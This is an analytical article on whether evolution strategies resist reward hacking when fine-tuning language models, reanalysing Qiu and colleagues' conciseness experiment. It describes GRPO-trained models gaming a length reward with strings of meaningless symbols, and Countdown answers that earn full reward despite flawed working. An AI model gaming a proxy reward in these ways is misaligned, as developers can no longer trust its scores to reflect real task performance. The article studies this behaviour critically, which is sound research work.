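# Does evolution-strategy fine-tuning of language models resist reward hacking?

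## Background: reward hacking, policy gradients and evolution strategies

Reward hacking occurs when a system in training scores highly on the reward its developers measure but fails at what they wanted. Evolution strategies (ES) are optimization methods that randomly change a system's parameters, score the changed versions and move the parameters towards the versions that scored better. ES date from the 1960s, and for most of their history researchers applied them to small problems.

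In September 2025, in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab and MIT used ES to fine-tune large language models. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights (the billions of numbers that determine a model's behaviour) of a model that can already write. When the team trained one model to give short answers, a standard reinforcement-learning method sometimes made it produce short strings of nonsense symbols, but ES did not. They concluded that ES is less prone to reward hacking. Judging that conclusion requires knowing what each method does to a model in a single training step.

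### Proxy reward and true objective

Developers who want a model to be correct, helpful or brief must train it on a number that stands in for that quality. The number is called the proxy reward, and the quality is the true objective. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes reward functions as often imperfect proxies that models frequently learn to exploit. In one of its examples, developers want careful step-by-step arguments and add points for visible signs of them, such as transition words and logical markers. A model can then raise its proxy reward without reasoning any better, by scattering "therefore" and "it follows that" through an answer whose steps do not follow from one another. A particular behaviour that earns reward without doing the task is called an exploit.

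A model learns to exploit its reward only if the reward has an exploit and the training method both finds it and reinforces it. The choice of method does not change which exploits the reward has, so if ES resists reward hacking, it must be because ES is less likely to find exploits or to reinforce them.

Reward hacking also depends on how strongly a run optimizes the proxy. Yang and colleagues cite a proof by Khalaf and colleagues that, when developers steer a finished model's outputs towards a proxy, true performance first improves and then declines as the steering gets stronger. A method may therefore look safe only because it optimizes the proxy less.

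### How GRPO trains a model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary and sampling one. Reinforcement learning treats each token as an action and the finished answer as an episode, and the reward usually comes only at the end. Policy-gradient methods sample answers and raise the probability of those that score well. They don't need the derivative of the reward, because they differentiate the model's probabilities and use the reward only as a multiplier.

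The policy-gradient method in the conciseness comparison is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the current model samples a group of answers, 64 of them in that paper. The reward function scores each answer, and GRPO converts the scores r into advantages by comparing each with its group:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

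GRPO raises the probability of an answer's tokens when the answer scores above its group's average (a positive advantage) and lowers it when the answer scores below (a negative advantage). Because an answer's advantage depends only on how it compares with the others in its group, developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other methods need, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

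In full, GRPO maximizes the following quantity, averaged over the tokens of each answer and over the answers in the group:

min( ρ·Â, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c)·Â ) − β·KL

Here ρ is the token's probability under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. The clip removes any gain from moving ρ more than a small distance c from 1, which limits how much one batch of answers can change the model. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the older method with the same clip, also trains a second network to predict the reward still to come at each position, so it can give each token its own credit. *FIPO* (2026) points out that GRPO instead gives every token in an answer the same credit, whatever it contributed.

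The last term, the KL penalty, needs more explanation, since the dispute over reward hacking turns partly on it. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(x) · log( π(x) / π_ref(x) )

Here π is the model being trained and π_ref is a reference, usually the base model (the model before fine-tuning). The sum runs over the possible next tokens. The divergence is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities. If the base model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and fine-tuning shifts them to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence at that position is about 0.37. If fine-tuning makes the model certain to emit a token that the base model gave a probability of 0.001, the divergence is about 6.9.

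The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes the model for moving away from the base model. With β = 0 the model can change in whatever way raises the reward. With a large β it stays close to the base model and gives up reward to do so. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. The penalty discourages nonsense, because a base model that writes sensible prose gives nonsense a very low probability. But KL divergence measures only distance from the base model, not whether the developers wanted the change, so it also penalizes a model that replies "Paris" where the base model would have written a full sentence.

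### How ES trains a model

One step of the version of ES that Qiu and colleagues use goes as follows, where θ is the model's current weights, N is the population size, σ is the noise scale and α is the learning rate.

1. Draw N random noise vectors ε₁ … ε_N, each with one number per weight, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Make N noisy copies of the model. Copy n has the weights θ + σεₙ.
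3. Let each copy answer the training prompts with greedy decoding, which always emits the most probable next token, so that one copy gives one fixed answer to each prompt.
4. Give each copy a single score Rₙ for all its answers together.
5. Turn the scores into z-scores: Zₙ = (Rₙ − mean(R)) / std(R).
6. Update the weights: θ ← θ + (α/N) Σ Zₙεₙ. Discard the copies and start again.

Suppose four copies are asked to answer briefly, and each copy's score is minus the number of extra characters it writes. The copies score −10, −20, −30 and −40. The mean is −25 and the standard deviation is about 11.2, which gives the z-scores below. The fourth column lists made-up noise draws for one of the billions of weights.

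| Copy | Score R | z-score Z | Noise ε on one weight | Z × ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 1.34 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | −20 | 0.45 | −1.1 | −0.49 |
| 3 | −30 | −0.45 | 0.2 | −0.09 |
| 4 | −40 | −1.34 | −0.9 | 1.21 |

The last column sums to 1.43. With α = 0.0005, the value Qiu and colleagues set for one of their tasks, the weight rises by 0.0005 × 1.43 / 4, or about 0.00018. The best copy had this weight nudged up and the worst had it nudged down, and both contribute to the increase. Every other weight is updated the same way, with the same four z-scores but different noise. Scores of −1, −2, −3 and −4 would have produced the same update, because z-scores keep only the relative spacing of the scores.

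No step here computes a gradient through the network, yet the weighted average in step 6 estimates one. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, write the identity as

∇ E[F(θ + σε)] = (1/σ) · E[F(θ + σε) · ε]

where F is the reward and E the average over the noise. The slope on the left belongs to the average reward of a cloud of noisy copies (the smoothed objective), which need not be the slope of the reward of the model at the centre. Qiu and colleagues fold the factor 1/σ into the learning rate.

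Most of their other changes to the textbook algorithm save memory or simplify the method. The program stores the random seeds and regenerates the noise from them. It also perturbs the model one layer at a time and subtracts the noise afterwards, so it never holds a second full set of weights for each copy. It restarts the random number generator with the same seed at every layer, so the noise partly repeats from layer to layer. In a preliminary check, the team found no significant difference from fully independent noise. They left out several refinements that the 2017 work relied on, including testing each noise vector together with its negative and replacing scores with ranks.

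### Noise in the weights, noise at each token

If GRPO sampled four answers with the scores in the table, their advantages would be the same four numbers: 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The two methods use these numbers differently in two ways.

One difference between GRPO and ES is where the randomness enters. GRPO keeps a single set of weights and samples every token at random. ES randomly perturbs the weights once per copy, and that perturbation determines everything the copy writes. OpenAI's plain-language account, *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017), describes reinforcement learning as "guess and check" on actions and ES as "guess and check" on parameters.

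The choice affects how noisy the gradient estimate is. Salimans and colleagues calculate that when each action is only weakly related to the final reward, and both methods explore by a similar amount, the variance of a simple policy-gradient estimate grows almost linearly with the number of actions, while the variance of the ES estimate does not depend on it. An answer hundreds of tokens long with one reward at the end fits this description fairly well. The choice also affects which behaviours training finds. On a simulated humanoid robot, ES found gaits such as walking sideways or backwards that the team never saw from the policy-gradient method they compared it with. Policy gradients had the advantage on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, because random actions occasionally pick up the key in the first level and a randomly perturbed network is very unlikely to.

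ES and GRPO also differ in what they assign credit to. ES gives each model one score, and its update does not involve individual tokens. GRPO gives each answer one score and applies it to all the answer's tokens, so an odd token in a high-scoring answer gets the same credit as its neighbours. Scoring whole models allows rewards that are awkward to spread over tokens. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), for example, the reward depends jointly on a model's direct answer and on a separate reply about that answer. The paper uses ES because each copy of the model can produce both before it is scored.

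The two differences usually occur together, but not always. *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) describes a hybrid that perturbs the weights as ES does and samples one answer from each noisy copy. It then converts the rewards into group-relative advantages and updates the model through the probabilities of its answers. Any explanation of why ES avoided an exploit should therefore specify which difference it relies on.

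### From small networks to language models

Salimans and colleagues, then at OpenAI, brought ES to deep reinforcement learning. Their robot-control networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, and OpenAI described a typical game-playing network as having about a million parameters. On 51 Atari games, ES did better than a published reinforcement-learning baseline on 23 and worse on 28, using three to ten times as much data. Its main appeal was easy parallel computing, because the machines had to exchange only scores, not gradients. According to Qiu and colleagues, this and later work used populations of 10,000 or more for networks of at most a few million parameters.

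Those figures made ES look impractical for language models. A 2019 theoretical analysis by Vemula and colleagues concluded that the amount of exploration needed in parameter space grows with the square of the number of parameters. Qiu and colleagues nonetheless fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters with a population of 30, so each step moved the model along a mixture of just 30 random directions. They do not know why so few are enough, but they suggest that fine-tuning a language model has a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that far fewer directions matter than the model has parameters. Salimans and colleagues had already illustrated the general point with a linear model. Giving the model every input twice doubles its parameters but does not make the problem harder, and ES with suitably rescaled noise behaves exactly as before.

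So ES can train large language models, and in one experiment it did so without the exploit that GRPO sometimes fell into. The question is whether that reflects a general resistance to reward hacking, and if so where the resistance comes from. Qiu and colleagues themselves appeal to smoothing and to the hazards of sampling token by token, and concede that direct evidence for their smoothing hypothesis is still missing. Four explanations are in play:

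- Noise in the weights smooths exploits away, because an exploit that survives only at one precise setting of the weights adds little to the average over noisy copies.
- ES optimizes less hard or more slowly, and its runs stop before they reach the exploit.
- ES stays closer to the base model, which does not write nonsense to begin with.
- Sampling at each token stumbles on exploits, such as one lucky symbol, that greedy copies with noisy weights seldom produce.

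## The conciseness experiment: design, results and limits

The observation behind all four explanations comes from one small experiment. Qiu and colleagues trained the same model to answer briefly, using ES in some runs and GRPO in others. They then compared how brief the model's answers became and how far the model had moved from its starting point.

### Two questions to train on, eight to test on

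The model was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters that its developer, Alibaba, had already trained to follow instructions. For each question the team wrote down the shortest correct answer, and the reward compared lengths:

R = −|len(y) − len(s)|

Here y is the model's answer, s is the shortest correct answer and len counts characters. The reward has a maximum of 0, reached when y and s have the same length, and falls by one point for each character of difference. It does not depend on which characters the answer contains.

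The training set had two questions. One was "Solve: 3 + 5 =", with the reference answer "8". The other was "If all birds can fly and penguins are birds, can penguins fly", with the reference answer "No". "No" is true of real penguins, but the premises imply "Yes". This hardly mattered for training, because any two characters earn the maximum reward on that question and "Yes" loses one point for its third letter.

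For testing, the team wrote eight other questions with very short answers, including "What is the capital of France?" (Paris), "What is 15% of 200?" (30), a request to translate "Hello" into Spanish (Hola) and "Name one primary color:" (Red). On the last question, the correct answer "Blue" loses a point because it is one character longer than "Red", while the wrong answer "Cat" loses nothing.

At every training step, both methods produced 30 answers to each training question. Under ES, 30 noisy copies of the model each gave one greedy answer, while GRPO sampled all 30 from the same model. Each run lasted 1,000 steps. For ES, the team tried three noise scales (σ = 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.0015) and set the learning rate to half of σ, so runs with more noise also took larger steps. For GRPO, they fixed the learning rate at 0.000005 and tried eleven KL penalty strengths (β = 0 and ten values spaced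 evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1). They repeated every setting with four random seeds, for a total of 12 ES runs and 44 GRPO runs.

After training, each model gave 20 sampled answers to each test question, 160 in all, whereas the copies used in ES training always answered greedily. The team recorded the mean reward and the mean KL divergence from the base model.

The divergence estimate is the average of r − 1 − log r over the tokens of sampled answers, where r is a token's probability under the base model divided by its probability under the fine-tuned one. With many sampled tokens, this average approaches the KL divergence. In the earlier example, fine-tuning shifts the probabilities of two tokens from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1. The common token contributes about 0.14 each time the model samples it and the rare one about 2.39, so the weighted average is 0.37, the same value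 as before. Nearly two thirds of that comes from a token the model samples one time in ten, so when answers are only a few tokens long, a few unusual draws can change the estimate considerably.

Qiu and colleagues use the divergence as a proxy for whether the model has kept its abilities, and they say it correlates strongly with question-answering performance, but their results table doesn't include accuracy. A model that answers "7" to "3 + 5 =" gets full marks while failing the task, so it is reward hacking just as a model that answers "#" is. The hacks they describe are strings of symbols, and a short, fluent, wrong answer would not stand out in either of the two numbers they report.

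### What the runs produced

The team rescaled the rewards before reporting them, so that 1 means a perfect match in length and 0 means a mismatch of 2,000 characters. They then kept only settings whose mean reward exceeded 0.85, which left four of the eleven GRPO settings and two of the three ES settings. The table's third column converts each mean reward back into characters, assuming the rescaling is linear.

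| Setting | Reward (mean ± standard deviation) | Mean mismatch in characters | KL divergence (mean ± standard deviation) | Hacks reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 266 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 258 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 178 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 238 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
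| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 222 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 162 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

When the KL penalty weight β was 0 or 0.01, models trained with GRPO sometimes hacked the reward by answering with short strings of meaningless symbols instead of words. Higher values of β prevented this. Models trained with ES never did it, although ES had no KL penalty to keep them near the base model. Qiu and colleagues concluded that ES is more robust against reward hacking and optimizes the reward differently.

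According to the paper, the right β probably differs from problem to problem and takes an extensive search to find. For this problem the search could have been short. The sweep's closest value to the 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath* was 0.0464, which gave a mean reward of 0.881 and no reported hacks, so a developer who started from that published default would probably never have seen the nonsensical outputs. ES still has a practical advantage here because it needed no penalty, but the choice of β seems to have been less delicate than the paper suggests.

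The two methods reached about the same reward. The best ES setting beat the best GRPO setting by 0.008, with a standard error of about 0.02. The difference in KL divergence is better supported. With σ = 0.001, ES had a divergence of 0.274, compared with 1.591 for the best GRPO setting. That gap is about three standard errors, though ES's reward was slightly lower. With σ = 0.0015, ES's divergence was about half of GRPO's, a gap of just under two standard errors.

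ES's reward also varied less from run to run. Qiu and colleagues put the standard deviation of GRPO's reward at 15.5 times that of ES, which is the largest GRPO value in the table (0.062) divided by the smallest ES value (0.004). Dividing GRPO's smallest value by ES's largest gives 0.038 / 0.008, or 4.75. This second ratio is the more natural one to quote because it compares the two settings with the best mean rewards. It is still rough, because a standard deviation from four runs is a poor estimate. If the runs vary normally, a true ratio anywhere from about 1.2 to 19 fits the data. ES is probably steadier, but the experiment can't establish by how much. This matters for hacking because only some GRPO runs hacked, and a method whose runs all end in nearly the same place is less likely to produce an occasional run that does.

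### A nonsense symbol earns exactly what the right answer earns

Here are six possible answers to the first training question, with the unscaled reward for each.

| Answer to "Solve: 3 + 5 =" | Characters | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 |
| # | 1 | 0 |
| (nothing) | 0 | −1 |
| 3 + 5 = 8 | 9 | −8 |
| The answer is 8. | 16 | −15 |

The three one-character answers tie for the maximum reward, so a model that already answers "8" gains nothing by switching to "#". The nonsense scores higher only than the longer correct answers. In many of the worrying cases of reward hacking, the exploit earns more than honest work, or the same for much less effort, so optimizing the reward well enough favours the exploit.

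Suppose that early in GRPO training the model samples a group of 30 answers to this question, of which one is "8", one is "#" and 28 are "The answer is 8." The mean reward is −14 and the standard deviation is about 3.7, so "8" and "#" each get an advantage of about +3.7, and the 28 sentences get about −0.27 each. GRPO then raises the probability of "8" and "#" equally strongly. Which one the model settles on depends on which it happens to sample more often in the early steps, and that depends largely on the base model's probabilities. A base model asked for a sum is far more likely to write "8" than "#", so most runs should end at the right answer, but an unlucky run could end at "#". This would be consistent with hacks that appear in some runs and not in others.

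The KL penalty separates answers that the length reward scores equally. As a made-up example, suppose the base model opens its answer with "8" 5% of the time and with "#" one time in a million. A model that always opens with "8" has then diverged by about 3.0 at that position, and one that always opens with "#" by about 13.8. Both get the same length reward, so any positive β gives the second a lower total reward. Whether a small β is enough depends on how large the penalty is relative to the advantages while training is settling on one of the two openings. In these runs, a β of 0.01 was too small at least some of the time, and no hacks were reported at 0.0167.

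The experiment measures which answer a training method reaches when several receive the same reward. ES reached words without a penalty to break the tie, and that result needs an explanation. It is weaker evidence about cases where the exploit earns more reward than the honest answer. If something about ES only favors one of two equally rewarded answers, a large enough difference in reward could override it, and the conciseness task does not test how large that difference would have to be.

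### Neither method came near the maximum test reward

On the linear reading, the best ES setting missed the target length by 162 characters on average and the other by 222. Those are large errors for questions with one-word answers. "The capital of France is Paris." is 26 characters longer than "Paris" and would score 0.987, so a model that answered every question in one plain sentence would score higher than every row of the table.

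This discrepancy could arise if most answers were close to the right length and a minority were very long. For example, if one answer in nine overshot by 2,000 characters and the rest matched exactly, the mean reward would be 0.889, the figure for ES with σ = 0.001. The team's plotted reward distributions fit this explanation, since those for ES peak near 1. Alternatively, the rescaling may not be linear, in which case the character counts in the table are wrong. Either way, the mean reward is well below 1, and both methods had room to improve.

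The eight reference answers are between one and five characters long, so a model that answered every test question with a single meaningless symbol would miss the reference length by fewer than two characters on average and score 0.999. A model that gave only empty answers would score 0.9986. A hack that spread to every question would therefore have produced a nearly perfect reward.

Qiu and colleagues point out that ES avoided hacking "despite achieving mean reward comparable to GRPO" at β = 0 and 0.01. But they removed the hacked models before averaging those two GRPO rows, so the comparison covers only GRPO runs that did not hack. If the hacked runs scored higher, as the arithmetic suggests a thoroughly hacked run would, then the experiment does not show that ES resists hacking at the reward level where hacking occurs, because ES may have stopped below it.

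### How many runs hacked

Qiu and colleagues do not report how many GRPO runs hacked the reward, but their table gives a rough bound for β = 0 and β = 0.01, which had four runs each. Both settings are marked for hacking, so at least one run hacked at each. Both also have a standard deviation, which requires at least two remaining runs. If the team excluded hacked runs entirely, then two to four of the eight runs hacked.

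The strength of the evidence depends heavily on how many GRPO runs hacked, which the paper does not report. None of the 12 ES runs did. If the method made no difference and the hacks fell at random among the 20 runs, the chance that all of them would be in GRPO runs is about 15 per cent with two hacks, about 5 per cent with three and about 1.4 per cent with four. The difference between the methods could therefore be unremarkable or fairly convincing.

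Zero hacks in four ES runs at a single setting is consistent with a hacking rate of up to 53 per cent of runs, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit. At that rate, four clean runs in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. Pooling all three noise scales gives 12 clean runs and lowers the limit to about 22 per cent. This pooling favours ES, because the runs with σ = 0.0005 apparently never passed the 0.85 cut-off, and a weakly trained model has had less opportunity to hack. Counting only the eight runs in the table, the limit is about 31 per cent. Lowering it below 5 per cent would take 59 clean runs.

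These limits are consistent with a great deal of hacking, but they are not evidence that any occurred. The best single estimate of the hacking rate from the ES runs is zero. However, GRPO's rate at low β, which is between a quarter and a half if the bound above is right, overlaps with the range that the ES runs cannot rule out.

The sweep over β included a value of about 0.028 that is missing from the table, which implies that its mean reward was at or below the 0.85 cut-off. The values on either side in the table, 0.0167 and 0.0464, both passed. Reward should vary smoothly with β, so this gap is probably run-to-run noise. With four runs per setting and standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.06, each mean is uncertain by 0.02 to 0.03. The same noise makes it hard to believe in a sharp boundary between β = 0.01, where GRPO hacked, and β = 0.0167, where it did not. The statistical limit of 53 per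 cent applies to clean GRPO settings as well as clean ES settings, so GRPO with a modest penalty looks as safe as ES by the same standard.

### KL divergence does not pick out the hacks

In the table, the settings marked for hacking have lower mean divergences from the base model (0.861 and 1.354) than the unmarked GRPO settings (1.591 and 1.384). One would expect the opposite, since a base model almost never writes strings of symbols. The lowest of the four comes from the runs with no KL penalty.

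Part of this must come from the exclusion of hacked models. The two low figures cover only the runs the team kept, and the runs it removed may be the ones that diverged furthest. Noise in the estimates explains some of it too, since the standard deviations range from half the size of the means to nearly their full size. Still, a penalty meant to hold the model near its starting point should produce lower divergence than no penalty, and there is no sign that it did among the runs the team kept.

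The more useful comparison for hacking is between GRPO with β = 0 and ES with σ = 0.0015. Their mean divergences from the base model are nearly the same, at 0.861 and 0.813, but the GRPO setting produced hacks and the ES setting did not. If ES avoided nonsense only because it stayed close to the base model, the two should have behaved more alike. The exclusion of hacked runs again weakens this comparison, because the paper does not report how far those runs had moved.

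Qiu and colleagues call low divergence at a given reward a better trade-off, and it is one for a developer who wants to preserve the model's other abilities. But divergence does not measure whether the short answers are correct.

### GRPO at lower learning rates

Qiu and colleagues ran a second sweep to test whether GRPO hacked because its learning rate was too high. They trained it at four learning rates, from 0.000002 to 0.000005, combined with β = 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, again with four seeds each.

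GRPO's reward and KL divergence both rose with the learning rate. At the two lowest rates, rewards stayed close to those of the base model whatever the value of β. At 0.000004, GRPO with β = 0 or 0.01 began to shorten its answers but remained behind ES. Its rewards peaked near the maximum only at 0.000005 with β = 0 or 0.01. These two combinations were the only ones in the sweep with a mean reward above 0.85, and they were also where the hacks occurred. Most of GRPO's best trade-offs in this sweep had rewards below 0.8 and divergences below 0.4. ES achieved better trade-offs across the whole range.

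Qiu and colleagues interpret this as a weakness of GRPO, arguing that it optimizes the reward only at settings that often break the model. The sweep supports their interpretation for the settings it covers. The results could also be explained by hacking depending on how hard a run optimizes the proxy reward, with GRPO hacking at the settings where it optimized that reward hardest.

The design does not clearly separate the two accounts. All runs lasted 1,000 steps, so a lower learning rate also meant less total training. A run at 0.000002 would need 2,500 steps to cover the same nominal distance as 1,000 steps at 0.000005, and no such run exists. The highest learning rate in the sweep also gave the best reward, so the optimum could lie above it. The sweep also omitted β = 0.0167, the value that gave GRPO its highest reward without reported hacks in the main experiment, so that value was never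 tested at other learning rates.

The ES side has a similar gap. Reward rose with each increase in σ and α, from apparently below 0.85 at the smallest setting to 0.889 at the middle one and 0.919 at the largest. KL divergence tripled between the last two. The team did not test larger settings. If ES does hack the length reward at some level of optimization, the hacking would be more likely to appear at larger settings or in longer runs.

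### From one experiment to a general claim

The claim that ES resists reward hacking is broader in summaries of the work than in the paper's section on the experiment. In that section, Qiu and colleagues say that ES did not exhibit any reward hacking in the experiment. In the introduction, they say that ES consistently maintains reasonable behaviour because it optimizes a distribution of models, which is harder to hack than a single model. In the impact statement of the February 2026 revision, they call ES "inherently less susceptible" to reward hacking. *Evolution Strategies vs Reinforcement Learning* (2025), on Cognizant's website, lists "no observable reward hacking" among the method's reliable properties, without tying the statement to a particular task.

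Qiu and colleagues used milder wording when they presented the paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Their abstract mentions "reduced susceptibility to reward hacking", and their slides and poster list "less tendency to reward hacking" among the method's advantages. The poster repeats the conciseness results with the same marks for hacked settings and adds no counts. The revised paper extended ES to mathematics problems and puzzles but added no evidence on hacking. Cognizant (2026) describes the new work as a broader test of reasoning and mentions reward hacking only in connection with the earlier experiments.

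The word "inherently" implies that the claim about the method should hold for other rewards and models. The argument for this is theoretical and rests on the smoothing effect of noise in the weights and the risk of sampling a single lucky token. The experiment shows the predicted pattern in a single setting, with one model, one reward, two training questions and one rival algorithm.

The conciseness experiment compared ES with GRPO, which may be unusually fragile on this kind of task. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that GRPO, although it shares properties with PPO, "exhibits collapse modes" that limit its reliability for concise reasoning. Mukherjee, in *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, encountered reward hacking in nearly the first GRPO experiment he tried, training a smaller Qwen model to summarize Reddit posts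 in 20 characters, with a KL penalty added to the standard code. Both cases support the observation that GRPO goes wrong when the reward concerns length. The difference found in the conciseness experiment may therefore be specific to ES and GRPO, and PPO might have behaved differently. Qiu and colleagues ran PPO on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, but not on conciseness.

Results on the Countdown task hint at how much the reward itself contributes to hacking. In Countdown, a model must combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target, and the reward checks whether the result is right. When tuning GRPO for this task, the team tried KL penalties of 0.001 and 0.005, both weaker than the 0.01 at which GRPO hacked the length reward, and they report no hacking. This is what one would expect if the conciseness hacks came mostly from a reward that accepts any string of the right length. It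 also means that the absence of hacks in ES runs on a well-checked task is weak evidence that ES resists hacking.

An online summary of the experiment, *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, describes the GRPO hacks and then says that ES "does have a couple of examples" too, though far fewer. This is most likely a misreading. The paper says that ES showed no hacking, and its results table marks only two settings, both GRPO. The figures plot mean reward against KL divergence and the spread of rewards, and neither kind of plot can show whether an answer consists of words or symbols. The summary also describes the reward as depending only on response length, leaving out the comparison with a reference answer.

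One reader of that summary raised a more substantial doubt, commenting that evolutionary methods in general hack their rewards about as much as reinforcement learning does. The reader later accepted that ES optimizes a smoothed reward but still doubted that exploits are generally more brittle than honest solutions. The conciseness experiment cannot settle either point, because it offered only one kind of exploit, which never earned more than the honest answer. Runs by other teams, on other tasks and with other rewards, are a better test.

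## Other language models trained with evolution strategies

The conciseness reward measured only length, so nonsense could satisfy it. Several teams have used ES to train language models on other rewards, including exact-answer checks, rule-based checks of whether the model followed instructions, and neural networks that predict human preferences. A run is informative about reward hacking only if its reward could be exploited and the team also judged the answers by another measure, and few of these runs meet both conditions.

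### Countdown, Sudoku, ARC-AGI and mathematics

Qiu and colleagues' main comparison of ES with reinforcement learning used the Countdown arithmetic puzzle, with 200 puzzles for training and 2,000 others for testing. Every method was allowed the same number of scored answers. ES raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct from 31.2% to 66.8%. PPO reached 55.1%, three versions of GRPO reached 52.8% to 57.0%, and Dr.GRPO, a variant that does not divide advantages by their standard deviation, reached 57.5%. ES also had the highest accuracy on the other six models. Its lead over the next-best method was widest on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model (60.5% against 43.8%) and narrowest on the 0.5-billion one (14.4% against 13.5%).

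A sample answer in the paper earned a reward of 1.1, apparently 1 for a correct expression and 0.1 for the required format. A well-formatted wrong answer would therefore earn one eleventh as much as a correct one. Correct answers are also hard to fake. The sample puzzle was to make 17 from 49, 41 and 73. Of the 192 ways to order the three numbers, choose two operations and place the brackets, eight give 17, so a random well-formed guess succeeds one time in 24, while a string of symbols never succeeds.

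A model could exploit this reward only through a flaw in the checker. For example, a checker that only evaluated the expression would accept "17" on its own. A model that found such a flaw would appear to solve almost every puzzle, but no method got any model above 67%, so probably neither ES nor reinforcement learning found one. Qiu and colleagues report no hacking even in the Dr.GRPO runs, which had no KL penalty.

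The puzzle experiments did not compare ES with any other method. On Sudoku with 4 × 4 grids, ES raised the share of test puzzles a 3-billion-parameter model solved from about 2% to 69.5%, according to the paper's main results, or 66.5%, according to its appendix. The test puzzles were new, but most of their solutions had appeared in training, because only 288 completed 4 × 4 grids exist and the 800 training puzzles probably covered nearly all of them.

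ARC-AGI is a benchmark of abstract puzzles in which a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Qiu and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter model write the rule as a Python function, and ES raised its accuracy from 0.2% to 29.5% on 200 tasks outside the training set. An obvious exploit is to store the example outputs in the function and return them, and the prompt included an instruction not to do this. Storing the examples would raise the training reward only if the reward included the score on those examples. It would not help on the new grid, so it cannot explain the rise in test accuracy.

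Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition math problems, with a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. It scored about the same as three published models that other teams had trained with PPO, GRPO and Dr.GRPO. Qiu and colleagues had no separate validation set, so they chose which ES checkpoints to present by their scores on the benchmarks themselves. Two of the three ES checkpoints came from steps 192 and 336. Choosing checkpoints this way hides any later decline in true performance, which is what over-optimizing a proxy would produce.

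Cognizant's *What Evolution Strategies for LLM Fine-Tuning Unlocked* (2026) lists reduced susceptibility to reward hacking among the advantages that ES retains on these harder tasks. The runs show that ES optimizes well when the reward is hard to hack, but they can't support the claim that it is less prone to hacking. That would require a task where some other method hacks the reward.

### Correct answers with incorrect working

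Exact-answer checks do not measure the reasoning that precedes the answer. In the sample Countdown answer, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, after 400 steps of ES, first tries 49 + 41 − 73, which is a correct solution, but adds 49 and 41 to get 80 and rejects it. It then gets three different multiplications wrong before arriving at 49 − (73 − 41), and still receives the full reward.

The sample Sudoku answer has a similar gap. After ES, the model lists each row's missing digits and then writes them in the correct order without giving a reason for the order. The rule it cites, that each row contains every digit once, allows 48 completed grids for that puzzle. The model wrote the only one that also satisfies the rules for columns and squares, but its explanation doesn't show how to find it.

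Flawed reasoning that ends in a correct answer is a problem only if the developers want sound reasoning as well as correct answers. In that case, the reward is an imperfect proxy and the flawed reasoning is an exploit. Two samples are too few to show how common this is or whether ES made it more common, since the base model may have reasoned just as badly. Training with GRPO on the same reward would give the model no more incentive to correct its reasoning.

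### Low-rank noise and an outside replication

Other groups have reduced the computing resources ES needs. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) introduced EGGROLL, which replaces the full set of noise numbers for each weight matrix with the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix normally needs about 16.8 million noise numbers per copy, but the thinnest version of EGGROLL needs 8,192. One GPU can then run many perturbed models at once, and in principle every answer in a batch can come from a different one. The team reports results competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks, and used populations of up to about a million to train a small language model from scratch. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) tested a refinement of the method in fourteen settings, on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Given equal time,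 their version did significantly better in eleven settings and significantly worse in none.

Larger populations could increase or decrease hacking. With more distinct copies, one of them is more likely to find an exploit, but each copy also has less influence on the update. EGGROLL's main language-model tasks cannot show which effect is stronger, because they are Countdown and mathematics benchmarks with exact answers.

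*ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from the company T-Tech, tested Qiu and colleagues' version of ES on Countdown, using Qwen2.5-7B and a population of 48. The paper's own method learned about as fast, and EGGROLL was well behind. ES therefore trains language models outside the laboratory that first reported it, but this test, too, did not involve a reward that a model could easily hack.

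### Rule-based checks on instructions

The ESSA experiments also include softer rewards. ESSA starts from a model that developers have already trained on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. That stage adds small matrices, called LoRA adapters, to some of the model's weights. Korotyshova and colleagues split each adapter into directions and a strength for each, then freeze the directions. Evolutionary search adjusts only the strengths, about 1,800 numbers for a 7-billion-parameter model in one typical setting. It uses CMA-ES, a form of ES that learns which shape of noise works best.

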